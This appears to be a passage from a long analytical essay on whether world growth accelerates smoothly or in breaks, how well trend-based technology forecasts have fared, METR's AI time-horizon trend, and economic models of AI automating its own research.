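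Garfinkel then turned to newer archaeological evidence. Researchers can estimate how a region's population changed by counting the radiocarbon-dated charcoal, bones and other remains from each period. Many of these population curves show a sharp surge, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming, followed by little growth or even decline. The surges were about as fast as estimated growth between the year 1 and 1500, so they give no sign that growth rates rose steadily in between.

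Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in his comments that he did not trust these curves. People who change how they live also change what they leave behind, so extra charcoal may reflect new habits instead of more people. Garfinkel put the chance that the radiocarbon evidence is useless for this question at about one in three. He conceded more about some genetic studies he had used. Another commenter pointed out that these studies estimate "effective population size", a measure of genetic diversity that can fall while the number of people rises, for example when one tribe wipes out another and takes its land.

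### Roodman's reply

Roodman replied in the same discussion that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of B. Kremer's theory in its simplest form requires a B of 1, but growth is hyperbolic for any B above 0, including Roodman's estimate of 0.55. Evidence against a B of 1 is therefore evidence against Kremer's version, but not against the broader idea of accelerating growth.

His other objection was that a test has to specify how the errors should behave, because any curve fits any data if the gaps between them count as random error. Usually the errors should be independent of each other. If someone fits world population with an S-curve that levels off in 1950, every later figure will lie above the curve, and a long run of errors in the same direction shows that the curve has the wrong shape. Kremer had checked for such patterns, but Garfinkel had compared an exponential with a hyperbola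 by the average size of their errors, which doesn't reveal them. Checking for patterns also weakens Garfinkel's imaginary history, because a smooth hyperbola fitted to a sudden jump from 0 to 2 percent would leave this kind of run.

But Roodman's model also does badly on this check, because its errors were in one direction in the nineteenth century and in the other after 1990. So correlated errors are a reason to doubt any single smooth curve, including Roodman's.

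### What the two sides conceded

Garfinkel accepted both criticisms. He agreed that whether B exceeds 0 is the more important question, and that his paper had switched confusingly between the two. He also agreed that he had never said what result would have supported the hyperbolic view, and he proposed a standard. The estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5, given accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a realistic treatment of random shocks. His own range, from −0.2 to 0.5, almost meets that standard, but it also includes 0, which would mean exponential growth, so the premodern data are compatible with nearly all the positions in the dispute.

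Roodman conceded that growth may well speed up in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all these episodes are over. Christiano, who mostly agreed with Roodman, conceded that the figures from the year 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use. In Kremer's figures, average growth rises from 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 to about 0.06 percent between then and 1500. Christiano noted that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for the year 1 could turn this acceleration into a slowdown. If there were 255 million people instead of 170 million, the two rates would be 0.042 and 0.033 percent.

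Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed about what to believe when the data are inconclusive. Christiano preferred continuous acceleration because it is simpler. A series of three exponentials needs more parameters and still fits growth since 1500 poorly. He also argued that the idea of separate revolutions comes from the same kind of historical guesswork that Garfinkel rejects elsewhere. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like two exponentials, and that historians' accounts of how economies worked should count at least as much as simplicity. He leaned towards a break but thought the two views were about equally plausible.

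### Arguments from history

Garfinkel's positive case for a break starts with where industrialisation happened. A very large share of the important inventions came from Britain, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technical progress. Kremer's theory does not explain why one small country would industrialise first, though it does not predict that the largest country would either.

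Garfinkel also argues that farming societies faced a limit on energy that industrial ones escaped. Farming societies got almost all their energy from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and a waterwheel could drive only machines next to it. Coal, and later electricity, removed that limit. Such barriers can matter a great deal in modern times too. For long periods, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, for reasons unrelated to population.

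Christiano gave less weight to Britain's lead, because a few centuries are a random fluctuation on a scale of ten thousand years and China might have industrialised soon afterwards. China's population appeared to more than double between 1700 and 1800, which looked to him like acceleration there too. Garfinkel attributed the surge largely to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grew on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. By one estimate, China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. In Kremer's model, a new crop counts as better technology, but these crops reached China because ships had crossed the Atlantic, not because China had more inventors. Even good population figures can therefore be a poor guide to the pace of invention.

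The two sides are partly compatible, because a break in total output doesn't require a sudden change anywhere. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, pointed out that an invention affects total output only in proportion to the size of the industry that uses it. Even a brilliant improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised the total, because nearly everyone farmed. Christiano similarly suggested that a small group can grow quickly for a long time before it is large enough to move the world total.

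### Yakovenko's two curves

The physicist Victor Yakovenko has since refitted the whole series up to 2023 and found both a gradual acceleration and a break. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, uses the equation

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

where N is population, and T and C are constants. The first term gives steady exponential growth. The second rises with population, and dominates once N is large.

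Up to about 1700, T is 2,800 years, so the steady part of growth is only 0.036 percent a year. (The abstract gives 2,080 years, which must be a slip, since the paper's other fitted values work only with 2,800.) The second term equals the first at a population of 390 million. Had the pre-1700 pattern continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people, a tenth of the actual number.

The constants of the population curve change around 1693. At a population of 580 million, the old curve implies growth of 0.09 percent a year and the new one 0.39 percent. From then until 2000, population almost exactly follows a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030, four years after von Foerster's date.

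The figures before 1800 come from HYDE, and so largely from McEvedy and Jones, which means the early curve adds no independent support for gradual acceleration. The later hyperbola rests on better data. Yakovenko attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and finds that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. But that correlation does not establish the cause, and Garfinkel points out that coal mattered little to world growth before the nineteenth century. Coal is therefore unlikely to have caused a change in 1693.

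After 2000, population falls below the hyperbola. Yakovenko adds a cut-off that replaces the hyperbola's infinite value with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. This peak is already too low. The United Nations (2024) put the population at 8.2 billion in 2024, and GlobeChart's statistics website, *World Population & Demographics*, gives 8.3 billion for January 2026. Yakovenko fitted slightly lower World Bank figures, which put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023. But at the 0.84 percent annual growth GlobeChart reports, these too would have passed 8.23 billion by about the end of 2025.

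The date looks wrong as well. For the population to peak in 2030, Yakovenko's formula requires growth to have slowed to about 0.4 percent by 2026, less than half the reported rate. The United Nations expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko allows that the decline might come a decade or two late, but nothing in his formula explains such a delay. He chose a symmetrical peak because it keeps the population from becoming infinite and fits the slowdown so far, but many other curves would do both.

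### Nielsen's claim that there was no take-off

Ron Nielsen, an Australian researcher, denies that there was any break in world economic growth. In *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, Nielsen (2016) plots 1 divided by world output, using Maddison's figures, which turns a hyperbola with a B of 1 into a straight line. Nielsen finds that a straight line fits the data well from the year 1000 to 1955, with no bend at the Industrial Revolution, and concludes that Galor's take-off from stagnation never happened.

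Part of this argument is sound, because a rapid speed-up is not in itself evidence of a break. Nielsen's curve, which reaches infinity in 1972, implies growth of 0.45 percent a year in 1750 and 1.4 percent in 1900, so the growth rate triples in 150 years while the equation stays the same.

The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Maddison has no figures between the years 1 and 1000, or between 1000 and 1500, and his figure for the year 1 is 77 percent above the curve. Plotting 1 divided by output also makes later deviations look smaller. A 10 percent deviation from the curve moves the point ten times as far when output is 100 as when it is 1,000. A break in the eighteenth or nineteenth century would therefore be much harder to see than an equally large one in the Middle Ages.

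Nielsen's regional results also contain breaks. In Africa, growth follows one hyperbola until about 1820 and then another that is 4.2 times as fast. Latin America appears to shift to a hyperbola 3.9 times as fast some time between 1500 and 1600. Nielsen links these changes to colonisation and the Spanish conquest but does not count them as take-offs, despite their size, because growth before them was slow but not zero. Most people who believe in a break would count them as breaks.

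Total output also does not test Galor's theory very directly, because income per person could take off while total output followed a smooth curve. Nielsen says that a separate analysis found no take-off in income per person either. But Maddison assumed that income stayed close to subsistence before 1500, so his early figures cannot be used to test whether it did.

### How much depends on the ancient data

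Average growth rates over very long periods are fairly reliable. Even if Kremer's population figure for 10,000 BCE were ten times too high, average growth between then and the year 1 would be 0.06 percent a year instead of 0.037, still far below the 1 percent that Newberry gives as typical since 1750. The rise in growth when people took up farming also has some independent support, since archaeologists have found signs of a sharp increase in births. But the ancient data cannot show whether growth sped up between the start of farming and the eve of industry, which is what distinguishes a hyperbola from a series of separate growth modes.

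Kremer's theory does not depend on the answer, because its central claim follows from non-rivalry. His comparison of isolated regions needs only rough population figures for 1500. Population estimates for the Americas before Columbus differ by at least a factor of five, but even five times Kremer's figure would leave them much less densely populated than the Old World. The evidence that best fits a hyperbola comes from the three centuries before 2000, when the data were better, but those centuries also contain the supposed break.

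Forecasts of a date for explosive growth depend much more on the ancient data. Roodman's B of 0.55, and therefore his median date of 2047, comes from a fit to twelve thousand years of figures, most of them guesses. Cold Takes argues that if better data ruled out gradual acceleration, the theoretical case for explosive growth driven by machines would be somewhat weaker but would remain. That seems right, because the case depends on whether machines can do research, and population estimates for 3000 BCE are not evidence about that.

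A break would not rule out another acceleration. Garfinkel reasons that if the growth rate has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50 percent. But two jumps several thousand years apart give almost no information about when a third would come.

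## How well have exponential forecasts done?

People have been extrapolating the progress of particular technologies since the 1930s, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Extrapolations of cost trends have been fairly accurate over ten or twenty years, sometimes much more accurate than expert opinion. Predictions of how people would use the cheaper technology have been much less accurate.

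### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years and bring the number to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, or about 40 percent growth a year.

The revised forecast held for roughly half a century. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. The forecast implied 25 doublings by 2021, which would give 77 billion transistors, and Apple's largest laptop processor that year had 57 billion. The Apple chip also has about 35 times the area of Intel's, so transistor density grew more slowly than the count. Bloom and colleagues found that the industry also needed far more researchers to sustain the doublings.

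Other measures of computing stopped following their trends much earlier. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stopped rising quickly around 2005 because faster chips overheated. By 2022 the fastest supercomputer was about ten times slower than the trend from 1993 to 2013 implied. By some industry estimates, the cost of a transistor has hardly fallen since about 2012, because each new generation of chips needs more expensive factories.

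Designers responded by using the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. They also turned to graphics processors and other specialised chips that do thousands of calculations at once. The price of computation therefore kept falling, but mainly for work that can be split into parts, such as training AI models. In 2000, transistor counts and clock speeds had both risen exponentially for decades. Extending those trends would have given accurate forecasts of transistor counts for another twenty years, but wrong forecasts of clock speeds within five.

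### Experience curves

Moore's law makes progress depend on time. The engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different cause in 1936, after studying aircraft factories. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he found that the cost of an aeroplane fell as a power of the number already built:

cost = C × Q^(−w)

Under Wright's law, also called an experience curve, the cost of a unit is C·Q^(−w), where Q is cumulative production, C is the cost of the first unit, and w determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost always falls by the same share. Wright studied only the manufacture of a fixed design, but later researchers applied his formula to technologies whose designs keep changing.

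Suppose w is 0.32, so that each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 percent, and that a battery costs $100 when factories have made 1,000. It will cost $80 after 2,000, $64 after 4,000 and $51 after 8,000. After about a million batteries, or ten doublings, it will cost $11.

If cumulative production grows by 26 percent a year, it doubles every three years, and the cost falls by about 7 percent a year. Wright's law then gives the same forecast as a version of Moore's law. The forecasts differ if production stops growing. If factories make the same number of batteries every year, each doubling of the total takes twice as long as the last, so under Wright's law the cost falls more and more slowly. The difference matters for policy because under Wright's law a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, while under Moore's law the cost falls over time regardless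 of how much the government buys.

### Forecasting the past

In 2013, Béla Nagy and three colleagues tested both laws and several alternatives on records of 62 technologies. Their abstract, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), ranks Wright's law first, with Moore's law close behind. They also reported that the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly, by about 2.5 percent for each additional year forecast ahead. The logarithmic error itself therefore roughly quadrupled when the forecast period doubled.

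*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law forecast too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Production of most technologies has grown fairly steadily, so past data provide little evidence about which law is right.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used hindcasting to work out how far such forecasts can be trusted. For each of 53 technologies, they estimated the cost trend from the data available by a past year, extended it, and compared the result with what happened. Many of the records had only 15 or 20 data points, so they pooled the errors from all the technologies.

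Their method starts each forecast from the latest actual cost instead of from a line fitted through all the data. If a breakthrough makes a technology unusually cheap this year, they assume that the gain will last, so lucky and unlucky years accumulate. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error of a forecast, in logarithms, is

K × √(h + h²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly surprise, h is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The h under the root comes from future surprises, and h²/m comes from having misjudged the trend. The table gives the typical error as a factor when K is 0.1, or about 10 percent.

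| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | From 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.88 |

A short record of past costs is almost as useful as a long one for forecasting next year's cost, but much less useful for forecasting the cost in twenty years. Forecast errors are larger when good years tend to follow good years, and Farmer and Lafond added a term to account for this. The trends of some technologies in their data also changed abruptly, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless.

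### Solar panels and nuclear power

Solar panels are the best-known success of this approach. Farmer and Lafond report that solar capacity cost $1,910 a watt in 1956 and 82 cents a watt in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Since 1980 the price had fallen by about 10 percent a year. They gave only about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. If the price had kept falling by 10 percent a year, it would have been about 26 cents by 2024, but wholesale prices were well under 20 cents by then.

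Official forecasters did much worse. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of solar costs from the models that inform climate policy. On average, these projections had the cost of a solar installation falling by 2.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, or 23 percent over the decade, and none had it falling by more than 6 percent a year. It actually fell by 15 percent a year, or about 80 percent over the decade. The International Energy Agency also repeatedly expected yearly solar installations to level off, but they kept rising.

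Experts erred in the other direction on nuclear power. For several decades, American forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three. The cost of nuclear electricity has generally doubled or tripled since the early plants, and the price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no lasting trend. An exponential fall in cost is common, but not every technology has one.

### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

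Cost forecasts are easy to score because they are numerical. Kurzweil also made predictions about daily life, and his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains enough of these about 2009 to test his accuracy. Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided them into 172 statements, which volunteers rated as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false.

| Who scored | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
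|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| Kurzweil, first count | 102 of 108 (94%) | not given |
| Kurzweil, second count | 127 of 147 (86%) | not given |

Kurzweil scores his own predictions about two to three times as high as outsiders do. Part of the gap comes from how people divide the text into separate predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so a single wrong idea earned half marks. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score when several statements depend on one mistaken assumption. But the two groups of volunteers rated the same 172 statements and their scores still differed by 12 percentage points, so much of the result depends on the judge.

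Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. In 2020, 34 volunteers rated 105 of them, and about 65 percent of the ratings were false or weakly false, compared with 24 percent true or weakly true. The five predictions they unanimously rejected all concerned virtual reality, such as the prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. Speech recognition and machine translation came much closer to what he had described, and he was more reliable on what computers would be able to do than on what people would want from them.

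IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil took up the study of trends because technology companies so often fail through bad timing. By that standard, a decade matters, which weakens the common defence that he was right about the direction and only a decade early. A fairer defence is that nobody scored other people's forecasts from 1999 in the same way, so we can't tell whether 42 percent is a poor result or an excellent one. Armstrong considers even 30 percent much better than chance, given how specific many of the predictions were.

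*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines predictions by Kurzweil, an optimist, and by two well-known critics of AI, the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

The most influential trend line in AI now comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and uses a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model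 works, since it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

| METR's estimate | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about one working week |

METR (2026) calculated in January that AI time horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months (110 days) by November. At that pace horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling.

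The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less sensitive because an error that makes every horizon twice as long doesn't change how fast the horizons grow.

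However, the slope could change if task length is a poor measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore grow quickly through that range without the model improving much. Difficulty rose much more between 30 minutes and 5 hours than between 3 and 30 minutes, although both are tenfold increases in length.

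The test also became too easy. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its older task set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Separately, METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

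### Tidy tasks and untidy ones

METR's original tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can mark the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* discusses the objection that this makes them unrealistic, and METR agrees that most paid work is messier. AI companies train models by rewarding them for correct answers, which works best on tasks like METR's. The November update included some work that calls for judgement, and the models did poorly at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

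*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's trend with figures from inside AI companies, using the stricter standard of 80 percent success. Extrapolating METR's chart gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That was 133 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own research tasks and 177 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

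The gap is smaller at a lower standard of success. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the OpenAI report that Naam used, estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Models can have a horizon of a few hours at 50 percent success and one of 12 minutes at 80 percent if they often fail at short tasks and often succeed at long ones. The 26.7 hours was also an estimate based on another index of AI capability, not a METR measurement. Even so, Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of ordinary work.

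### Forecasts that were too high and too low

Forecasters have missed METR's trend in both directions. Early in 2025, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought there were good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that this had not happened. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that, and models passed 8 hours about six months later.

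*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the opposite mistake, a forecast that was too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and in March she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours. The working-week figure of about 40 hours lies between her two forecasts, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

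People who expected AI to stall have made larger errors. For example, in July 2025, when the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5 percent. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version.

The speed of that progress depends on the scale used. The score rose about 20-fold, the share of unsolved problems fell 40-fold, and the odds of solving a problem rose more than 700-fold. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, whereas a degree always stands for the same change in temperature. A percentage score must flatten as it nears 100, whatever happens to the underlying ability, while a time horizon has no upper limit. A claim that AI is improving exponentially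 is therefore always about a particular indicator.

### Why some trends last longer than others

A trend is more likely to last if there are many ways to improve the indicator it tracks. Clock speed depended on one route, and heat blocked it. The price of computation could keep falling through smaller transistors, parallel processors or specialised chips, so the failure of one mattered less. For the same reason, a trend in a broad measure of AI ability is more likely to last than a trend in the size of the largest model.

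Growth in spending can also make a trend look more durable than it is. Suppose a company quadruples its spending on computing every year, and each dollar buys three times as much useful work as it did the year before. The total amount of useful work grows 12-fold a year, doubling every 3.3 months. If spending stops growing, the total grows only threefold a year, doubling every 7.6 months, even though engineers are improving their methods as fast as before.

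In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser applied this kind of reasoning to AI. They extended the growth in the computing used to train the largest models and found that by about 2026 its cost would exceed the entire output of the United States. They were right that such growth could not last, but AI could still improve through better algorithms and training methods. Companies have been shifting computing towards training by trial and reward, and *METR Time Horizons* makes the narrower forecast that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of the total. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

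Selection makes the past look more predictable than it was. People seldom keep decades of price records for a product that failed, and those who cite Moore's law rarely mention clock speed. Nuclear power and solar panels both came into practical use in the late 1950s. Nobody then had a long enough record to know that solar panels would get more than a thousand times cheaper and nuclear power would get more expensive.

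The length of the record also limits how far ahead a trend line is useful. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about the trend adds as much error as future surprises when the forecast horizon, h, equals the length of the record, m, and adds more beyond that point. METR's faster pace dates only from about 2023, so it is a reasonable guide to the next two or three years but a poor one to the 2030s. If AI can do tasks of one working week in late 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months leads to tasks of about 20 working years by late 2029, while a doubling time of seven months leads to tasks of about eight months. Cotra doubts that the measure will mean much at such lengths, because a project of several years is mostly a bundle of shorter tasks that a team can divide up.

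## Can machines supply the research effort that people no longer do?

A trend line for AI does not explain why progress should speed up or slow down. Progress could speed up because AI systems have begun to do the research that produces better AI. If machines could do the work of researchers, more output could again lead to more ideas without population growth, restoring the feedback loop that broke when families shrank. Progress would then accelerate only if each improvement added research effort faster than further improvements became harder to find.

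### Good's argument

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build one better than itself. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left implicit the step in which the second machine designs a third, the third a fourth, and so on.

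"Unquestionably" is too strong. The argument gives a reason to expect each machine to build a better one, but it doesn't establish how much better the next one will be or how long it will take to build. Suppose the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third 5 percent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 percent better than the third, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than 22 percent better than the first.

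### When the loop speeds up

The idea production function can fill the gap. Let A now stand for how efficiently AI uses computing power. If a new algorithm halves the computation that one AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So if machines do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, research effort is proportional to A. Leaving out constants,

new ideas per year = A^λ × A^φ

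growth rate of A = A^(λ − β), where β = 1 − φ

As before, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. This is the same as r = λ/β being greater than 1, where r is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

The table shows how long it takes to double A when λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

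| | r = 0.8 (β = 0.75) | r = 1 (β = 0.6) | r = 1.2 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 31 months | 12 months | 6.4 months |
| Twentieth doubling | 87 months | 12 months | 3.2 months |
| All twenty together | 64 years | 20 years | 11 years |

If r is 1.2, the growth rate rises by 7 percent with each doubling, and the formula reaches infinity after 15 years. If r is 0.8, the growth rate falls by 10 percent with each doubling, and progress slows but never stops.

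The starting pace matters as much as r. If AI researchers worked so fast that the first doubling took a month, all the times in the table would be one-twelfth as long. Even with r at 0.8, AI would become a thousand times more efficient in 17 months. A value of r below 1 therefore rules out lasting acceleration, but not a very large burst of progress.

Ord points out that this is a "labour explosion", because A measures how many AI workers the chips can support, not how clever each one is. AI systems could also work on making their successors cleverer, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

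### The conditions of Aghion, Jones and Jones

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones work out the conditions for each of their two kinds of explosion. If machines do all the work of making goods while technology improves at a steady rate, the growth rate of output rises forever but is finite at every date (Type I). If machines also do all the research, output can become infinite in finite time (Type II). Their model assumes that the number of research machines grows with the economy and that λ is 1. Under those assumptions, a Type II explosion happens whenever φ is above 0, which is the same as r being above 1. Bloom's figures imply a φ of about 0.8 and an r of 5 for computer chips, but a φ of about −2 and an r of a third for the whole economy.

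Machines need not do everything. Let a be the share of goods-making tasks that machines do, b their share of research tasks, and σ the strength with which ideas raise output. A Type II explosion then requires

σ/(1 − a) × b/(1 − φ) > 1

If a, b and φ are all one half, the left side is 2σ, so the condition holds only if σ is above one half. The condition can still hold when φ is −2, which is much less favourable, because the extra output pays for more machines. With σ at 1 and machines doing 90 percent of research, it holds if they also do more than 70 percent of goods-making tasks.

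This result assumes that plenty of machine work can make up for scarce human work. If every task is essential and hard to replace, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and only complete automation leads to infinity. Aghion and colleagues also doubt that φ is above 0. An AI system could read far more of the scientific literature than a person, which would remove one cause of slowing research. But it would be searching in the same places, where people had already made the easy discoveries.

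### Current estimates of r

Economists estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff numbers at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of the two gives 1.07. He compares this with estimates by other researchers:

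| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cost of running and training AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Image recognition, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Image recognition, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. The main difficulty is measuring efficiency. The falling price of running models of a given quality suggests that efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year, which would make r about 1.4. Another team retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and found that most of the gains appear only in very large models. The gains that don't depend on size come to about 9 percent a year, which would make r about 0.1.

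Tadepalli also argues that one value of r is not enough. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than a top researcher in the field, which he finds implausible. He therefore separates efficiency (how much work AI does with a given amount of computation) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). If only efficiency improves, research is limited by how fast people finish the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Each has its own r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1.

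His estimate for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. It relies on METR's time horizons and on an assumption about how research work divides into long and short tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work still left to people. When he drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both values exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one.

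### Does computing power set the limit?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the need to run experiments, which may be the biggest obstacle. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. A million machine researchers could propose far more ideas than OpenAI's staff, but with the same chips they could not test many more.

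How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. If it can't, extra researchers add nothing once all the chips are busy. If it can, they will still help by choosing experiments more carefully, running them at a smaller scale and stopping failures early. One attempt to estimate the degree of substitution from past spending gave results ranging from none to easy substitution.

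Estimates differ widely on how much overall progress speeds up when AI makes staff more productive. In early 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its AI model Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic said they would need to be roughly ten times more productive still, or about 40 times in all, before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagrees, and guesses that making staff five times as fast would be enough. Neither estimate comes from an experiment. If progress rises as a power of staff speed, making staff ten times as fast would speed up progress about 1.5-fold on Anthropic's figure and 2.7-fold on Redwood's.

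Chips could also be a limit in another way. If most better algorithms help only large models, they are of little use without more computing power to train such models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, whereas doubling T alone raises capability to 20,000. They offer a more hopeful explanation too. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed number of chips, they might have found different ones.

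The same economists estimate how strong the loop is now, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. For progress to accelerate without more chips or people, a one-point gain, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, must make research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. Even if the staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain is right, each point raised productivity by only about 9 percent, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Reaching 15 percent a point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

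On this evidence, the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to very useful in research, so the latest models may add more than that per point. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The company would hardly have done that unless the agents were worth the computing they used. But a share above 1 percent cannot grow another 100-fold.

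### How fast the loop can turn

The equations above assume that every improvement feeds back immediately, but researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and proves that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Otherwise, only a finite number of rounds can fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount.

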